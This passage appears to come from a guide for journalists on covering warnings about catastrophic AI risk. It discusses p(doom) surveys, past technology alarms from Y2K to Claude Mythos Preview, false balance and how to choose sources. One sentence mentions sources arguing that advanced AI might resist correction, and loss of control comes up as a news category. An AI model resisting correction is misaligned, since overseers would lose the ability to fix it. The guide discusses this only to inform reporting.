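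The same survey also asked how much risk people would accept, which few others do. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) says the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. That support doesn't invalidate the answers, but it belongs in the story, along with how respondents were chosen.

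In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. People can hold this policy preference because they worry about job losses or surveillance, as well as extinction. The result is not directly comparable with the AI Impacts survey, in which 35% preferred slower progress and 38% faster, because that survey did not offer stopping as an option and a different group of researchers answered it.

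*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that a group's average forecast can change because different people are forecasting, even if nobody has changed their mind. The June timelines survey dealt with this by comparing the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with their own answers to the same question nine months earlier. A reporter should look for this kind of comparison before writing that "experts are growing more worried".

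### Whether a small chance deserves a big story

Newspapers around the world covered an asteroid that had a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth and could, at worst, have destroyed a city. By that standard, even a much smaller chance of human extinction would be news. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is equivalent to about 30 million.

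Axios compares a 10% p(doom) to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Nobody would accept that from an aircraft maker. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because engineers can calculate crash risk from decades of flights and nobody can do that for superintelligence, but the lack of data is no reason to feel reassured.

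Multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss can make any disaster look newsworthy, even an invented one. Somebody could make up a threat to all human life, give it a one-in-a-million chance, and claim 8,000 expected deaths. The result is only as reliable as the probability, so a reporter should ask for a mechanism and some evidence before doing the multiplication. The warnings about AI have both, although the evidence is weaker for the later steps of the argument. They also come from many people who understand the technology, and this is enough to justify serious and prominent coverage.

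Not every new p(doom) estimate is newsworthy. A famous researcher who repeats last year's 10% has added nothing. When someone moves from 2% to 10%, or from 10% to 2%, and can name the evidence that changed their mind, the story should lead with that evidence, and the number can go in the second paragraph.

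## Earlier media alarms about technology and what they show

Earlier alarms about technology have a mixed record. Newspapers have announced the end of the world before, as skeptics of the AI warnings often point out, and an editor who remembers the Year 2000 computer problem may hesitate to run another story about machines and doomsday. Some past alarms were wrong, but others may have prevented the harm they predicted, and people who said there was nothing to worry about made some of the deadliest mistakes.

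| Case | Who warned, and their interest | Evidence at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists, who put their own research at risk | Reasoning about possible accidents | Little danger found |
| Year 2000 problem | Programmers and consultants, many paid to fix it | Real programs that failed when tested | Few serious failures |
| "Grey goo", 1986 | A promoter of nanotechnology | Theory about machines nobody had built | Nobody has built them |
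| Large Hadron Collider, 2008 | Critics outside the project | Speculative physics | No harm |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI, its developer | Samples of its writing | Little misuse found that year |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic, its developer | Flaws it found in real software | Abilities largely confirmed |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Doctors and epidemiologists | Fast-rising case counts | Millions of deaths |
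| Asbestos, 1898 | A British factory inspector | Sick workers | Hundreds of thousands of deaths |
| Tobacco, 1950 | Medical researchers | Large studies of patients | Millions of deaths |

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. He planned to join bacterial genes to those of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned to warn him that the result might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't rule that out, so he postponed the experiment.

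In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop the riskiest experiments until an international meeting could assess them. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everybody complied. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February, with 16 journalists watching, and most agreed to resume work under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health issued the rules in 1976. Precautions increased with the danger, from ordinary laboratory practice for routine experiments to airlocks and protective clothing for the most hazardous. Some experiments had to use bacteria so weakened that about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

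Nobody had fallen ill from recombinant DNA when scientists appealed for a pause in 1974, so their warning rested on reasoning alone. But the warning was also evidence of their sincerity, because by giving it they jeopardised the freedom on which their work depended, as Fredrickson (1991) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Fredrickson, who became director of the National Institutes of Health in July 1975, describes the years of hearings, draft laws and court cases that followed. James Watson, who had helped to write the appeal, later called the pause "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations.

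The most alarming coverage came after the scientists had acted. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* describes a June 1976 cover of the *Boston Phoenix* that read "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who had been feuding with Harvard for years, called a public hearing and warned of a creation that might destroy its creator. The city halted the research for six months while a panel of residents heard 75 hours of testimony. The panel unanimously let the research go ahead, under rules slightly stricter than the national ones. TIME's *DOOMSDAY*, a ten-page account of the affair, appeared in 1977, after the national rules had come into force.

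Within a few years, experience had shown that the dangers were minimal, and the authorities relaxed the rules. The Harvard geneticist George Church, who worked on the research from the start, told the Crimson that the fear was "overblown and under blown at the same time". People had worried about accidental releases, he said, and completely ignored the possibility of someone using the technique for bioterrorism.

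### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Anyone could test for the fault. In Columbia Engineering's oral history of the problem, the Canadian programmer Peter de Jager recalls setting his computer's clock to just before midnight on December 31, 1999, and switching the computer off. When he turned it back on ten minutes later, it showed the year as 1984. In 1993 he wrote an article that *Computerworld* headlined "Doomsday 2000", and warning people about the problem became his full-time job.

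The Y2K computer fault was real, even though a whole industry was making money from fear of it by 1999. The forecasts of its effects were much less reliable. According to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, experts in late 1998 expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into equipment to fail. A year later, tests suggested 0.001%, making the earlier forecast at least 2,000 times too high.

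The United States spent about $100 billion on the Year 2000 computer problem. When 2000 arrived, some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice and a spy satellite system worked less well than usual, but nothing caused serious disruption. The Senate committee on the problem concluded that the money had been well spent, but it was not an independent judge, because it had spent almost two years urging organisations to prepare.

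In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist Quiggin reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that most of the money was wasted and that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke. He had argued this in 1999 too, so he also had a reputation to defend. His best evidence comes from places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and a British task force advised travellers to avoid the country for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did most of the small businesses that had ignored the problem.

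The Conversation replies that software companies sent their fixes worldwide, so those who prepared also protected those who didn't. Newsday adds that many countries relied less on computers than the United States did. Deseret News reports that the committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, told the Senate that some foreign organisations had been too embarrassed to report their failures. Quiggin, who had considered similar objections, pointed out that computers were everywhere in Italy, and that if a country could get by on other people's fixes, Australia could have saved most of the A$12 billion it spent.

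People who say the Y2K repairs were necessary and people who say they were wasted effort are probably both right, but about different machines. Programmers found faults in banks, hospitals and pension systems that needed fixing before 2000, while other people checked fax machines and microwave ovens for no good reason. The forecast that civilisation would collapse was wrong.

The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Year 2000 failures would happen during 1999, as computers began to process dates in the following year. That implied about twice as many failures in 2000. Nobody had reported a critical failure by late 1999, so a reporter could sensibly have forecast close to none for 2000. Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's international work on the problem, told Columbia Engineering that he had been confident because failures were not increasing. He still stored dried food and filled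 his baths with water, because as a Year 2000 expert he would have felt very silly if his family had been caught without them.

### Grey goo and black holes

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He wrote that if such machines got loose and used living things as raw material, they could destroy life on Earth within days. Drexler was promoting nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, and he used this "grey goo" scenario to explain how it might go wrong. The evidence was theoretical. Living cells copy themselves, but nobody knew how to build a microscopic machine that did so, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's design could not work.

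The story reached British front pages in 2003, when newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo. He wrote the following year that he had never used the expression and did not believe in the danger. In 2004 Drexler himself argued that nanotechnology factories would not need machines that could copy themselves. That summer, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they saw no sign of such machines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about whether the ultra-small particles already in some products were safe to breathe, a question that had received far less publicity.

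Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Two critics sued in Hawaii in March 2008 to stop the collider. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, often with more energy than the collider could produce, had been striking the Earth for billions of years without destroying it.

That reply has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes. Cosmic rays hit these stars too, and astronomers can see that the stars have survived for a very long time.

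Much of the press treated September 10, 2008, the day the Large Hadron Collider started up, as the possible end of the world. The operators were only sending beams around the ring that day, so no particles collided. Nine days later an electrical fault shut the machine down for over a year. It has since run for many years without making a detectable black hole.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

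In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing, but released only a small version. The company said people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published samples, including a news story about unicorns in the Andes that it had chosen from ten attempts. Several reporters got to try the model before outside researchers could. Many headlines called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", although OpenAI had said its decision was an experiment and might be wrong.

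OpenAI had a commercial reason to welcome the attention, since it set up a for-profit arm the following month. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer science graduates had built and published a similar model.

GPT-2 is fair evidence that OpenAI overestimated the danger of one model, though people still cite it as proof that AI companies raise false alarms. OpenAI was more accurate about the kind of harm, because by 2023 people were using much stronger models to write phishing emails and fill fake news sites.

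Seven years later, a company again withheld a model because it was dangerous, and some of the same people were involved. Dario Amodei, who had helped create GPT-2, was now running Anthropic. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company published a 244-page description of the model without announcing any plan to sell the model.

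Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers and reported that the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) took the restriction seriously from the first day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Sam Altman, whose company, OpenAI, had held back GPT-2, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing.

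Software flaws can be checked, which makes this claim easier to judge than the one about GPT-2. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, gives these results for a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Checked so far, nearly all by six outside security firms | 1,752 |
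| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |

Mythos was usually right that a flaw existed, but more than a third of the flaws it rated as serious were either less serious than rated or didn't exist. Anthropic also says its partners have found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, but it doesn't give a similar breakdown for them.

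The same update cites outside evidence. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. Anthropic selected this evidence, so a reporter should read what Mozilla and the institute published. But they are separate organisations, and both sets of findings suggest that Mythos was more capable than earlier models. Altman may have been right that Anthropic enjoyed the publicity, but Mythos could do most of what Anthropic said it could.

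It is harder to show that holding the model back prevented any attacks. By May 22 Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to software maintainers, who had fixed 75. When it later expanded the programme, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. That period ends in 2027, and reporters should check then whether the prediction came true.

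### The 2023 headlines and how they faded

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it the same month he registered his own AI company. No major developer paused. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers. Altman then asked a Senate committee to regulate the industry, and the one-sentence statement about extinction followed on May 30.

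Many journalists were more interested in the signatories than in the claim. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes a researcher who called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and a reply from the director of the Center for AI Safety. Readers learn a good deal about motives but nothing about how AI might kill everyone or why it might not.

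Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) asked whether AI developers who warned about their own work were so different from the Manhattan Project veterans who founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. John Mecklin, the *Bulletin*'s editor, thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the downsides of AI seriously. The comparison is imperfect because the atomic scientists were warning about a bomb that had already destroyed two cities.

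Some governments responded. In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit at which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Later that month, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within five days, and news coverage shifted to the struggle for control of the company. By February 2025, the mood among politicians had changed too. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and Britain dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute.

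The alarm faded even though AI had become much more capable and nobody had shown that people could control a superintelligence, so its fading is little evidence about the danger. It also doesn't show that the signatories were wrong, because neither the letter nor the statement predicted a disaster by 2025. Anyone who did predict one by then was wrong, and reporters should say so.

### When reassurance was the mistake

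On January 31, 2020, the news site Vox asked on Twitter whether the new coronavirus would become a deadly pandemic, and answered "No." It deleted the post in March. BuzzFeed had told its readers to worry about flu instead of the coronavirus, and the *Washington Post* ran a headline calling flu a much bigger threat "for now".

The comparison with flu was accurate. Flu had killed thousands of Americans that winter, and the coronavirus had not yet killed any that doctors knew of. But flu came back every year, while coronavirus cases were growing extremely quickly. The World Health Organization's first daily report listed 282 confirmed cases. The report for January 31, eleven days later, listed 9,826, about 35 times as many. Some of the increase came from better testing, but the growth was still a reason to doubt that the total at the time meant much. The organisation later estimated that the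 pandemic led to nearly 15 million deaths in its first two years.

These journalists were trying to prevent panic, and some were repeating what health officials had told them. A reporter who writes that AI has killed few people so far could make the same mistake, because the current death toll matters less than whether the danger is growing. The comparison with COVID-19 is limited because epidemiologists could count cases and had seen earlier epidemics grow, while nobody has comparable data for superintelligence.

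Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by breathing in the fibres, usually takes decades to appear, so a factory could look safe for most of its workers' careers. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* puts the deaths from it in the hundreds of thousands. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of such cases, concludes that people in authority ignored early warnings and even "loud and late" ones.

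Warnings about smoking had better evidence behind them and faced a better-organised opponent. Large studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. The cigarette companies worked together to dispute the link, and many newspapers that earned money from cigarette advertisements printed the companies' denials alongside the findings. The US Surgeon General did not formally conclude that smoking caused lung cancer until 1964.

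In all three cases, the harm was already happening to identifiable people when the warnings began. The cases show that reassuring news coverage can contribute to deaths, but they don't show that the warnings about superintelligence are right, because it has no victims to examine.

### Amy Orben's cycle of technology panics

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) offers the best-known explanation of why such fears keep returning. Orben, a psychologist, studied worries about what new media do to children. In 1941 an American paediatrician reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and compared them to alcoholics. Later generations worried about comic books, television, video games and smartphones in much the same words.

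Orben describes a cycle with four stages:

1. A new technology spreads, and people blame it for a change in society that already worries them.
2. Politicians get credit for taking the worry seriously, and ask scientists to find the answer.
3. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology.
4. Their results come too slowly to guide policy. A newer technology appears, the worry moves to that, and the cycle begins again.

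Parts of Orben's account fit AI well. Politicians have held hearings and commissioned research, and the evidence lags behind the technology. Orben also notes that researchers gain money and attention from panics, which journalists may want to keep in mind when interviewing people who study AI risk.

Other parts of the pattern fit AI badly. The panics Orben describes were about children's health and behaviour, and the critics generally thought they were immune themselves. Today many of the people who build AI warn about it, and they count themselves among the possible victims. The fear has also returned to AI as it improved, instead of moving to a new technology.

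Orben finds that panics about technology usually end because people become interested in something else, not because anyone has established whether the technology is harmful. Orben also expects harmful technologies to be invented eventually, writing that "it is just a matter of time until they are." The paper therefore doesn't show that fears about technology are always false, though people sometimes cite it that way. It also describes a dilemma from the technology scholar David Collingridge. By the time a technology's harms are obvious, society depends on it so heavily that controlling it is slow and expensive.

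### "Earlier panics were wrong, so this one is"

This argument is reasonable only if the earlier warnings were wrong and there are enough similar cases to judge from. If both are true, a reporter should want better evidence before believing the next warning of the same type.

A disaster that people prevented can look the same afterward as one that was never going to happen. Uenuma (2019) argues in *20 Years Later, the Y2K bug seems like a joke* that the Year 2000 problem seems funny now because people took it seriously then. The software engineer Anthony Finkelstein gives the opposite view in the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*. He compares those who claimed credit for preventing a disaster to a man selling tiger repellent in a London high street, who can truthfully say that none of his customers has been hurt.

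A reporter can often get better evidence on whether precautions prevented harm by looking for people who took none. Italy's experience, for example, suggests that the Year 2000 problem was smaller than forecast, though less strongly because Italy also benefited from software fixes made elsewhere. Authorities could relax the rules on recombinant DNA because researchers learned more as they kept working with the altered bacteria. Likewise, AI companies that say their safeguards have prevented harm should be able to show what their models do with the safeguards off.

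The historical record also cannot contain a correct warning of human extinction. Imagine a thousand planets where people hear ten such warnings over the centuries. On some planets, one of the warnings is right and everyone dies. Journalists on the surviving planets find that all ten of their warnings were wrong, whether people died out on one planet or on 900. Our survival therefore can't show that warnings of extinction are always false. This doesn't make extinction any more likely. Smaller disasters leave survivors to write about them, so they can still show how well people predict danger.

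Even without that problem, a run of false alarms is weaker evidence against the next warning than it seems. Suppose one in ten warnings of catastrophe is right. The chance that ten in a row are wrong is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Ten false alarms would therefore be unsurprising even if the next warning had a 10% chance of being right, which is about the chance that Hinton and several other researchers give for an AI catastrophe.

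The result also depends on which cases people count. None of the four catastrophes forecast from recombinant DNA, the Year 2000 problem, grey goo and the collider happened. But if the list also includes COVID-19, asbestos and tobacco, three of the seven warnings were right. Somebody picked the famous cases on both lists, so neither list shows how often such warnings are right.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics had complained of unnecessary health or environmental regulation, and found that only four were false alarms. One was a mass vaccination in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About a third of the 88 cases involved real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

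Those numbers depend heavily on the definitions. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed risk and scientists were later confident that it did not exist. They therefore left out the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which frightened many parents into refusing the vaccine but which no regulator had acted on. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, objected to this definition in an article on Cambridge Network and complained that the researchers had left genetically modified crops and mobile phones among the unsettled cases. If every unsettled case proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33.

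The study was part of a European Environment Agency project that favours early precautions, so both sides had a preferred answer. Their dispute still shows that the same 88 cases can support either "false alarms are rare" or "false alarms are common". A source who says that such panics "always" turn out to be nothing should be able to say which cases they counted and whether asbestos was among them.

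A reporter can ask how closely an old case resembles the new one, rather than counting past alarms. Physicists could check the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth against stars that had survived the same kind of collisions. Nothing in nature provides a similar test for superintelligence. Grey goo, the fear of runaway self-replicating nanomachines, is a closer match because it also concerns a machine that nobody has built. That fear faded partly because the technology made little progress, whereas AI has progressed quickly. The comparison gives some reason to doubt elaborate theories about imaginary machines, but little reason to expect that AI will stall.

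The opposite argument is just as weak. Experts were right about tobacco while the industry denied it, but they had evidence from patients, and their being right does not make every expert warning correct.

### What the old cases do support

Dates are usually the least reliable part of a forecast. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. I. J. Good's deadline for an ultraintelligent machine also passed without one. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them decades old. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

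A missed date doesn't mean the event will never happen, as Simon's chess computer shows. Forecasts can also be too cautious. Many people underestimated how fast the coronavirus would spread, and experts recently underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. A reporter should therefore distrust a precise date from either side and look up the speaker's earlier predictions.

People also tend to fear the wrong version of a harm. People in Cambridge worried about bacteria escaping from a laboratory and gave little thought to terrorists. Newspapers wrote about grey goo while scientists wanted to know whether ordinary nanoparticles damaged the lungs. A reporter who covers only the AI extinction scenario may miss a less dramatic danger from the same systems, such as companies handing over decisions they can no longer check.

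Whether anyone acts on a warning depends on who would suffer and who would be blamed. Quiggin points out that managers who spent too much on the Year 2000 problem could claim success when nothing happened, while those who advised waiting risked their careers if anything failed. Phillimore and Davison observe in *A precautionary tale* that companies and governments that routinely oppose environmental precautions championed precautions against the Year 2000 problem. The damage would have struck their own computers on a known date. A warning about superintelligence has no such date, and a company that slows down may lose business to its rivals, so nobody should expect the same response without outside pressure.

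None of this guarantees fair coverage afterwards. Looking back 25 years later, Quiggin writes in *Y2K* that everyone claimed victory, including the people who had predicted collapse. A programmer replied in the comments that the press would always find a negative story. If nothing went wrong, the programmer said, it would report that people who had prepared had wasted their money and that people who hadn't were lucky but stupid.

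Reporters have often paid more attention to personalities than to evidence. Grey goo became front-page news when Prince Charles seemed to fear it, 17 years after Drexler's book and without any new discovery. OpenAI's boardroom fight in 2023 drew far more coverage than any safety test published that year. Reporters can check a story for this problem by taking out the famous name and seeing whether anything new is left.

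De Jager noticed the same habit in 1999. By then he believed the worst Year 2000 faults were under control, and he said so whenever reporters asked. They suspected he was afraid to fly and kept asking where he would be at midnight on New Year's Eve, so he spent that night on a plane to London. Earlier that year, the *Toronto Star* wanted to photograph him with his survival supplies. It decided not to send anyone after he said he had none, only the full cupboards that any sensible Canadian keeps for snowstorms.

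## Choosing sources, wording and headlines

A reporter who has checked a warning thoroughly can still mislead readers by quoting the wrong people or writing a careless headline. Most of what the reporter learned won't fit in the story, so the quotations and headline have to show how strong the evidence is.

### False balance

Most journalists learn to quote both sides of a dispute. This becomes false balance when they give equal standing to positions with unequal evidence. The best-known study, Boykoff and Boykoff's *Balance as bias* (2004), sampled 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that discussed whether people were contributing to the warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that they were and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Another 35% reported both views but emphasised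 the human contribution, which was closest to what climate scientists thought.

*Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined coverage of climate change from 2005 to 2019 in five English-speaking countries. Of 2,662 articles that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90% described them accurately and fewer than 6% were falsely balanced. People still cite the earlier figures as if they described newspapers today.

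False balance misleads readers. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) gave 327 people different articles about vaccines and autism. Those who read claims both for and against a link were more likely to believe, wrongly, that experts were divided. In Nieman Reports' *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*, the journalism professor Sharon Dunwoody explains that a journalist who quotes both sides means that the truth is somewhere in the story, but readers conclude that nobody knows what is true.

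Dunwoody's remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, which means telling readers where the evidence and expert opinion lie as well as what each side says. The reporter has to find out and report what most people who have studied the question think, but doesn't have to decide who is right.

Quoting both sides may make experts seem more divided than they are, even when readers are told how many experts hold each view. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed people how many experts on a panel took each view of a film or an economic question. Some also read one comment from each side. They perceived less agreement among the experts than people who saw only the numbers, and they were worse at telling issues on which the experts agreed from issues on which they didn't.

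Imundo and Rapp got a more encouraging result in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian's argument made people think scientists agreed less, but this effect disappeared among those who then read a statement of which side the evidence supported. Rapp told Northwestern University (2022) that readers use the experts' consensus when a story reminds them of it. The experiments differ in too many ways to show why one remedy worked better. Still, a reporter loses nothing by stating the weight of opinion plainly and putting it after the opposing quotations.

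### Weighing the evidence when experts disagree

A reporter who writes "most scientists agree" that superintelligent AI will cause human extinction, or that it won't, is claiming a consensus that doesn't exist. The experts are split, and nobody has measured what a superintelligence does. Climate reporters, by contrast, can cite temperature records and the agreement of about 97% of the relevant experts.

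Weight-of-evidence reporting still works for smaller claims, because the evidence for AI's rapid progress is much stronger than the evidence for the later steps towards extinction. A story can describe the evidence for each step separately, and where experts disagree it can describe the disagreement:

No experiment can yet show whether superintelligent AI would kill people, and researchers disagree about how likely that is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, at least half put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human power at 5% or less, but more than four in ten put it at 10% or more.

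Journalists often make the mistake of choosing the two most quotable people. A story that quotes only Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks doom is almost certain, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is almost impossible, leaves out the middle of the range, where most researchers' answers fall. Koehler's experiment on films used a similar pairing of each film's most favourable review with its harshest. If a story has room for only two sources, at least one should come from the middle of the range.

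Another mistake is to balance a claim with a response that doesn't address it. If one source explains why advanced AI might resist correction and the next calls the warnings marketing, the second source has questioned motives and left the technical argument unanswered. The reporter should find someone who will dispute that argument, or tell readers that no one they asked would.

Whether AI is dangerous is also a separate question from what governments should do about it. Boykoff and Boykoff counted it as bias when newspapers gave equal attention to voluntary and compulsory measures against global warming, as 78% of the relevant articles did. The blog Inkstain (2008) objected that this confused scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. The objection is right and applies to AI too. Two people who both put the risk at 5% may disagree about a ban because one cares more about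 the medicines AI might discover. Evidence can't settle that disagreement, so journalists are right to follow their traditional practice of giving both sides a fair hearing.

### Whom to ask about what

No one is an expert on the whole argument. Someone who helped invent neural networks may know no more about viruses than the reporter does, so it is better to split a warning into questions and find a source for each.

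| Question in the story | Who can help | What they can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do what the company says? | A machine-learning researcher who has tested similar models | What a far more capable system would do |
| Could an AI agent hide in a real computer network? | A security engineer who defends such networks | Whether an AI system would develop lasting aims |
| Could a chatbot help someone make a deadlier virus? | A virologist who knows what the laboratory work involves | How fast AI will improve |
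| Is the reasoning behind a "10% chance" sound? | A forecaster with a public record, or a statistician | The true probability |
| Would companies give AI that much control? | An economist who studies how businesses adopt technology | Whether the AI would be safe |

Columbia Journalism Review's *How to report better on artificial intelligence* gives similar advice about products. When a company claimed that its tool would revolutionise mental health care, the linguist Emily Bender advised asking people who know how therapy works. Reporters at *The Dallas Morning News* consulted experts about Social Sentinel, a company that said it could use students' social media posts to identify those at risk of harming themselves. The experts told them that nobody can reliably predict suicidal thoughts from a single post.

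At least one source should have no stake in the answer, even if the story discloses the other sources' interests. People have a stake if they would lose money, a grant, a job or the argument of their last book by being wrong. People in neighbouring fields often have no stake. For example, a statistician who has never written about AI can say whether 12 failures in 400 runs mean anything. The reporter should send this person the original report, not a summary, and allow time to read it.

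At the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* conference, Akshat Rathi, who covers climate for Bloomberg, called it a red flag when a story about AI cites no experts. Another speaker, Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, looks for the lowest-paid people in a technology company, such as those who label data, because they may be readier to talk than better-paid colleagues. These workers may know whether the company does the safety checks it advertises, though they are unlikely to know whether superintelligence would be fatal.

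### Which risks the news covers

Critics often complain that the news is full of stories about AI destroying the world. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an AI model to identify and categorize the harms each article mentioned. The model found at least one harm in 16,312 articles.

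| Kind of risk | Share of those articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Even 7.2% makes the subject look more common than it was, because the percentage leaves out articles that mentioned no harm. Existential risk appeared in only about 2.8% of the full collection of 42,853 articles. The sample excludes articles behind paywalls and nearly everything in other languages, and a manual check found that the model had put about 15% of harms in a plainly wrong category. Those errors could shift the figure somewhat, but probably not enough to make existential risk a dominant subject. The data stop in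 October 2024, so they can't show how much coverage has changed since.

Existential risk appeared most often in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and least often in Africa. In North America the figure was 6.7%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%). The figure was 23.1% among right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but the sample included too few of them for a reporter to give that number much weight.

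In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers compared 12,385 articles from six countries. Harms to the economy, society and the environment appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Misuse was most common in Australian coverage, at 38.6%, and least common in American coverage, at 31.1%.

That study grouped extinction under failures and limits of AI systems rather than in a separate category. Within that group, left-leaning American outlets tended to write about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones tended to write about AI that might wipe out humanity. Only about 6% of the American articles came from right-leaning outlets, so the finding is tentative. It is still useful to editors whose readers mostly share one political outlook, because those readers may have heard about only one of these concerns.

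*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) labelled 12,924 articles by the moral of the story and reported a cautionary bias in North American news. This is compatible with the low figures for existential risk, because a cautionary story can be about something else, such as students cheating with chatbots.

### Adapting the guides to hype

The published advice on covering AI mostly aims to stop reporters from advertising products. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to change society slowly, analysed more than 50 articles from five major publications for AI as Normal Technology's *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*. They found that the articles made false comparisons between AI and people, repeated exaggerated or untestable claims, treated company staff as neutral, and played down limitations. For example, they identified 19 problems in a 2019 *New York Times* article about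 Bakpax, an educational product that shut down in 2022. Nearly all the article's sources were company spokespeople.

Much of this advice applies unchanged to warnings. A reporter should never print "90% accuracy" or "a 90% chance of doom" without explaining where the number came from. But some of the rules would produce bad journalism if reporters didn't adapt them for covering risk.

| Advice for stories about products | Change for stories about risk |
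|---|---|
| Avoid unjustified claims about future progress | Print forecasts, but label them and give their basis, date and conditions |
| Don't describe AI as acting without human supervision | Describe what it did without supervision, and who set it up |
| Don't compare AI with human skills | Compare them on a named task, with the result |
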